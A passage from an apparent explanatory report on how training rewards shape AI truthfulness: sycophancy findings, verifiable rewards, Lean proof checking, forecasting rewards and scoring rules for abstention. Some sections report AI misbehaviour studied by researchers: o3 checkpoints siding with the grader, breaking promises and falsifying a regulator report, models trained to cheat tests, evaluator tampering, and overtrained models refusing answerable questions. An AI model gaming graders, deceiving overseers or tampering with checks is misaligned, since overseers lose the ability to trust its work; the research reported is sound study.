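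The rule works better if it separates kinds of sycophancy by whether there is a right answer. The middle column of this table roughly classifies some of the findings.

| Finding | Is there a cheap check? | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Yes, look the work up | Expired |
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | Yes, use questions with known answers | Expired |
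| Invented names of software packages | Yes, look the package up | Weakened |
| False statements in niche subjects | No, needs a specialist | Weakened |
| Uneven choice of "random" numbers | Yes, count them | Strengthened |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | No, often no right answer | Strengthened |

Citations, abandoned answers and praise fit the rule that models are less reliable where their output is hard to check. Package names fit less well, since a program can check them instantly and models still invent some. Random numbers are a clear counterexample. Perhaps an easy check helps only when developers have a reason to use it, and they have little reason to check random numbers because few customers choose a model for them.

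Queen and Zou compared models, not training methods, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so their results can't show that a checkable reward caused any of these improvements. Developers are also most likely to know about and train against widely cited weaknesses, sometimes using the prompts from the original paper. A finding can also count as expired based on the overall trend while the effect is still strong in individual models.

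The result on abandoned answers may not extend to long arguments. Researchers put seven models under sustained pressure from a misinformed user. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News) reports weaknesses that a single exchange might not reveal.

### Siding with the grader

None of these studies can show whether a model has learned particular habits that please judges, such as agreeing, or a general tendency to work out and do whatever the grader rewards. A model with the general tendency would behave like one that does what its developers intended, except where the grader rewards something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish the two. They call the general tendency *reward-seeking*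 and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers change those beliefs and observe what happens. They have a language model write thousands of fictional memos, news stories and papers that all describe the same invented preference, for example that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. They then train a copy of the model under study on these documents. This is more complicated than stating the preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

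An early version of the method, which described one party's preference at a time, did not work. A model that learned that the grader liked double quotes might conclude that users liked them too, and use them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants feature *f* and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's code shows the feature, the measure is

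$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where logit *R* is the natural logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm is there because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, even if the model's preference is strong.

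To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which had started out favouring the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, how far the checkpoints favored one over the other changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later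 checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises.

Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

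| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the rounded rates. Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's written reasoning sometimes included statements that the leadership wanted honesty and that the grader would run tests, followed by a plan to break the promise. The gap was also small early and large late in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

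The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it more dishonest, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much less dishonest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, possibly because they all discussed honesty at length.

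The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one of the coding-style choices, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than those cheats.

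The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training a released model would get. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief, and the grader in this run was not human. The study therefore does not prove that RLHF produces the same tendency, although a policy that tracks its grader would do well under almost any reward.

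The experiment also measured broken promises and falsified reports, not factual errors. If the tendency carries over to factual answers, a more accurate grader would make such a policy more truthful wherever the policy predicted that this grader would score its answers. The policy would have no particular incentive to be truthful on questions that no grader covers.

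## Answer keys, tests and proof checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program takes the judge's place, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer earns nothing.

### How a program turns an answer into a reward

Suppose the training set contains the question "You toss a fair coin three times. What is the probability of exactly two heads?" and the stored answer 3/8. One round of training then goes as follows:

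1. The policy writes several responses, say eight. Each contains some reasoning and puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box on the last line.
2. An extraction rule copies the final answer and discards the rest.
3. A matching rule puts the extracted answer and the stored one into a standard form and compares them, so that "0.375" should match "3/8".
4. A match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch earns 0.
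5. The training algorithm compares the eight rewards with one another.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, does the last step by giving response *i* an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If two of the eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from the question.

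Most mistakes in this process happen at steps 2 and 3. Gupta and Joshi collected audits of the rule-based checkers that developers use for mathematics. At least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, and between 42% and 65% on general science questions. In one set of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had failed over language, formatting or notation. Wrongful rejections slow training and can lower the accuracy it reaches, but they don't reward falsehoods. Checkers do sometimes accept wrong answers, though, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

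The program also does not check how the policy got its answer. A response that reaches 3/8 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward. On a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels, RLVR-trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The reward therefore measures whether the short final answer is correct but not whether the explanation is, though readers often rely on the explanation.

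For computer code, unit tests replace the answer key. The reward program runs the policy's code on stored inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output matches. Since no test suite covers every input, tests tend to accept wrong code. When researchers gave HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. Another team used an automated attacker on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, the attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests are much less reliable if the policy can edit them. In one experiment, a small model learned to tamper with its evaluator in 99.9% of cases and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

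### Why the signal works so well

With a sound checker, the false acceptance rate *f* is close to zero and the policy can't raise it by writing better prose, so it can earn more reward only by being right more often. Checking also takes very little compute, so the program can grade fresh answers after every update. In mathematics and programming, checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so a simple program can train a model to do things its developers can't.

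The measured gains can be very large. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. However, some such gains don't depend on the rewards being correct. When another team rewarded the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards did little for other families of models, and most of the gain disappeared on newer problems. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them.

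Problems that nobody has solved don't have this weakness. In August 2026 OpenAI began training an internal model that later resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By 21 September it had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. No answer key existed for any of them. These results show how far models have come in a subject where a program can check the work, but not how much of the model's ability came from verifiable rewards, since better pretraining and more computing power would help too.

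### What a proof checker certifies

New theorems need a different kind of check, and most researchers use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Someone states the theorem in Lean, and the policy then writes a proof in the same language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the reward is 1. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. However, the reward function must reject proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, or that assume extra axioms.

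On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by its internal model, with results on 372 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

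About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with the sign error, because the next step would not follow. The three withdrawals among the roughly 400 papers without code reflect only the errors people found in a day, so they don't give an error rate.

The Lean code needs some checking as well. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends asking whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper and whether the code compiles before believing that a computer has verified the paper. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an audit of the proofs on a personal website, lists two more checks, which are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second, separate kernel also accepts it. The second kernel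 is a precaution against bugs, such as one the Xena post mentions that was found in Lean's own kernel.

Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem takes the most human judgment. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because no proof of the statement will ever compile. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 4 is true, because there are no such numbers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs that found empty statements like this and others that nobody could prove.

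Statements can also be very long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right, according to the post, is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable because a slip in a definition would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof is less reassuring when a policy writes both the statement and the proof, because the policy can then get more reward by choosing statements it can prove. One system in Gupta and Joshi's survey translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

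In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. The six papers released with the proof also claim that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem doesn't cover, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check* (2026) explains.

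Even when the statements match, the written proof may differ from the checked one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, but the original argument was still wrong. They also found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release, where one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function and the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is mistaken, and the theorem stands in any case. Like an answer key, a reward for proofs that compile leaves the prose unchecked.

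These problems don't make proof checking a weak signal. It replaces the question "Is this 100-page argument right?" with "Is this what we meant?", which a competent person can often answer in minutes. But someone still has to answer it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include several leading experts on Lean, welcome large-scale formalisation but think that a hurried effort could do lasting damage.

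### Sorting questions by the check they allow

Few of the questions people ask a chatbot have a formal statement. The table sorts questions by who or what can supply a label.

| Kind of question | Example | Source of the label | Delay | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Does this proof establish the theorem? | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | The formal statement isn't the intended one |
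| Recorded fact | When did Marie Curie win the chemistry prize? | A key that someone compiled from records | None once the key exists | Wrong or outdated entries, missed paraphrases |
| Future event | Who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine? | News reports or official records | Days to decades | Leaked answers, vague wording, luck |
| Expert judgment | Is this treatment plan sound? | Specialists | Hours to months | Oversights and disagreement |
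| Contested or evaluative | Should the minimum wage rise? | Nobody whose ruling all sides accept | No end point | Majority opinion treated as truth |

A question can move up the table if someone makes its answer easier to check. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists. The challenge had no formal check, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts later judged that one of the proofs OpenAI had been confident in was incorrect, while at least five others were probably right. If the proofs had been written in Lean, software could have checked them formally, without relying on expert opinion.

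Developers who can't afford specialists often use an AI judge with a checklist instead. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical checklist items and 19.8% of scientific ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. As the policy trained against this judge, the share of newly accepted medical items that were accepted wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

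Even answer keys based on recorded facts contain mistakes and go out of date. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, is an example. Its 817 questions target falsehoods that people often repeat, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, along with superstitions, conspiracy theories and misquotations. The researchers picked many of them because GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, got them wrong. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so a high score today may only mean that a model has seen the corrections to these myths. It is weak evidence of how the model handles misconceptions that have spread since 2021.

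A single reply can also contain several kinds of claim. An answer about the minimum wage might give the year a law passed, estimate its effect on employment and call the result fair. A grader can check the year against an answer key. Economists can argue about the estimate, but nothing in the table can settle whether the result is fair.

### Forecasts, where the truth arrives late

Nobody knows the answer to a question about the future when it is asked, so the policy can't earn reward by repeating what a rater already believes. The disadvantage is that developers must wait for the outcome before they can score the answer. They avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ended, so the model still has to predict them.

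Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a training set this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One language model read 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions about each, with answers taken from the article. A second model threw out 60% of the roughly 745,000 questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle them. It then chose the best question from each article, but more than 40% of these contained their own answer. Further filtering left 52,183 questions. A model trained on the unfiltered questions instead became worse at forecasting.

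The policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had to name an answer and state the probability *q* that it was right. A second model checked whether the answer matched. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, which gives

$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

They compared three rewards. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one left the model so overconfident that its Brier score was below zero, worse than if it had stated a probability of 0 every time. The Brier score alone improved both calibration and accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because it gained little by guessing. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right and it says so, its expected score is 0.05², or 0.0025, compared with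 0 for "Unknown". Adding the two rewards together raises that guess's expected score to 0.0525 without encouraging the model to misstate its confidence, because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy rose further.

On 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size. Today's models are far better than both, but the comparison still shows the effect of the reward.

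Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no events with the reward −(*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 5–10% improvement in Brier score from this kind of training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live events instead of past ones, for eight consecutive days as results came in. Their accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved from day to day.

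Forecasting rewards are noisy because each event happens only once. If the event occurs, a reckless forecast of 100% scores better than a careful forecast of 70%. The noise should cancel out over many different questions, but if the policy sees the same ones repeatedly, it may learn the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting* warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training, a sign that the model has stopped reasoning about the evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it. Information about the outcome can also leak to agents that search the web. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the policy with the highest reward is also the best forecaster, but only on the assumption that no such information reaches it early.

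Forecasts also work only for questions whose answers will eventually be recorded. Election results and prices can be checked on a known date. But fifty years after a government falls, people may still disagree about why, and a forecast of the climate in 2080 can't be scored in time to train a model now.

### Does truthfulness carry over?

The last two rows of the table cover much of what people want from AI. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the tasks ahead "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". Developers who rely on checkable rewards therefore have to hope that truthfulness about mathematics, code and forecasts carries over to medicine and history. As with questions that raters know well, the training data can't show whether it does.

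To find out, researchers could train a model only on questions with automatic checks, then have specialists spend weeks grading its answers to open-ended questions. They could compare these grades with the grades for answers the same model gave before training. Experiments so far have tested this less directly.

The best evidence for carry-over comes from Chandak and colleagues. Training their model on forecasts also improved its calibration on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), none of which involves forecasting. Good calibration can evidently carry over from one subject to another, but all three benchmarks have answer keys and short answers, so the result only shows carry-over between kinds of checkable question.

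In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes they had just made, and the models became more willing to reveal hidden objectives when asked. To find out why, the researchers collected very hard questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. Most of the effect on honesty disappeared when they trained the model to give correct verdicts on these answers, against its apparent belief, and much of it came back when they trained the model to give incorrect verdicts that matched its belief.

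This finding complicates the use of answer keys to teach honesty, because a key rewards the true answer whether or not the model believes it. When the model is confidently mistaken, it may learn to say what the key says instead of what it thinks, and these are the questions where it has most to learn from the key. The experiment trained the model to imitate written examples rather than using RLVR, so the effect may be weaker or stronger under a reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that rewarding truthfulness guarantees honesty only under certain conditions.

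Other evidence suggests that ability and truthfulness can develop separately. In the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the model broke more promises as reinforcement learning for capabilities increased, unless it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. *K-Bench* (2026) measured how well AI agents handled real requests from scientists. The share of assessments that flagged a model for overclaiming ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% and did not follow overall quality. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same overall score, but Luna was flagged for overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments and Opus 5 in 32.6%. *K-Bench* compares finished models, so it can't attribute the difference to any particular reward. But if accuracy on checkable tasks reliably brought truthfulness with it, two models of such similar quality should not differ this much.

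*K-Bench* also suggests a way to depend less on carry-over. A program can record whether the agent opened the source it cites or ran any check on its own results, even if it can't judge the agent's scientific conclusion. These records don't establish that the conclusion is true, and a policy could learn to perform these steps without really checking anything. But the records allow a reward function to score part of an open-ended answer without depending on whether a person finds it persuasive.

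## Scoring rules that pay for admitting uncertainty

The usual reward for a checkable question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores no more than a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never does worse than abstaining, however little the model knows. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, while an abstention always scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

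Most public benchmarks have the same flaw. Of the ten popular ones Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, has AI graders mark replies to real user requests out of ten. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with invented facts could get 5 or 6. Since companies use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, they may favour models that guess even if their own training rewards do not.

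Two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained instead of guessing. When the researchers told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

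### Why rare facts go wrong

Kalai and colleagues also give a statistical reason why models have gaps in their knowledge even if their training text contains no errors. Pretraining teaches a model to produce statements roughly as often as they occur in the text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows patterns, but birthdays don't. A model that has never read a person's birthday can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

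To estimate how often this happens, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability when the facts are random and unrelated to one another, is

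$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

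Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). "Calibrated" here refers to a small δ, not to the confidence a model states in words, and the result applies only to pretrained models. A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. Post-training can move a language model toward this behavior if the reward allows it.

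The bound doesn't cover every kind of error. Books and articles usually get many mentions online, so few should count as rare facts, yet early chatbots often invented citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

### The price of a wrong answer

Their remedy is to give some credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while abstaining always scores *t*, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* = 0.75 and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it should abstain. Over 100 such questions, answering would score about 60 points and abstaining would score 75.

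A penalty has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad\text{so a threshold of } t \text{ needs a penalty of } L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A confidence threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. In the example, with a penalty of 3, answering now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is again better.

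Exams have used such penalties for decades, including earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the 2026 paper, proposed stating the penalty in each question. (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) If the question doesn't state the penalty, the model has to guess how much an error matters, which varies widely. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. With a stated penalty, the same model can guess in an exam and abstain where errors do serious harm.

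Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is less impressive, because for that case the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain.

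Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. People rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a developer who trains with stated penalties still has to choose a threshold for ordinary conversation.

### Training with a penalty for errors

The simplest reward of this kind gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters this way in *TruthRL*. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the model should in theory answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

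Like DeepSeek, they used GRPO. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all responses in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group. With three reward levels, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could read retrieved documents:

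| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the new one lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the errors. The trained model also mostly abstained when it should have. On a subset of questions that hardly any method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. It did worse on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Even with documents, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones there, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

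Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for an abstention, which imply confidence thresholds of 25% and 75%. As expected, the share of abstentions rose with the reward, from 15.4% at −0.5 to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. The researchers concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they scored all three models as if an abstention were worth 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with that reward scores higher, with about 52 points per 100 questions against 49. The best reward depends on how much errors harm users.

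Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could previously answer. R-Tuning, an older method, finds questions that the model fails to answer, relabels them "I don't know" and trains the model to imitate those labels. Wei and colleagues tested a version that counted a question as unknown if all 256 attempts failed. After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the +1, 0, −1 reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

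Reinforcement learning can lead to such a collapse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work in which a policy that could abstain ended up always abstaining. GRPO offers little help at that point, because when all the sampled responses to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the group gives no evidence that an answer would have received a higher reward.

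### Paying for an accurate probability

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold. A stated probability is more useful, because readers can apply their own threshold. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

The Brier score is the standard example. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated probability. The penalty is (*q* − *y*)², and its average is

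$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the second term by altering *q*, so the penalty is lowest when *q* = *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The difference has to be squared because if the penalty were just the distance between *q* and *y*, the average would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, and the model would do best by claiming certainty.

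On its own, though, a proper score doesn't reward a model for answering correctly. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a perfect Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Models whose accuracy collapsed this way produced replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

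Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem by adding a point for being right:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2, \qquad \text{with an average of } p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it gains nothing by answering badly to make its confidence look accurate.

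Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that scored its stated confidence as well as its answers. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, and removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under a right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other datasets, calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward, but fell to 0.21 with the new one. That is a clear improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for readers to rely on the model's stated confidence.

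This reward is the same function that Chandak and colleagues called the Brier score in their forecasting experiments, where the model often answered "Unknown". Mathematically, the model should still have given its best guess, but on hard questions the gain from guessing was so small that the model may not have learned to do so.

The relative weight of the two parts also matters. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the average reward for an accurate report becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. The model then gets a higher average reward by giving up and reporting a confidence of 0 than by trying. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with this reward, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest HotpotQA questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one collection of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. Because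 a flawed reward does not always cause this failure, a successful run is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. When the researchers combined it with one point for a right answer, giving up became the better choice whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues also show that confidence scores and abstention thresholds are closely related. Stating 70% is like agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. If a developer scores the answer at each threshold *t* with the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*), gives that threshold a weight of 2(1 − *t*) and adds everything up, the total is

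$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

which is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Other weights give other proper rewards, and a developer can choose them to make overconfidence cost more than underconfidence.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

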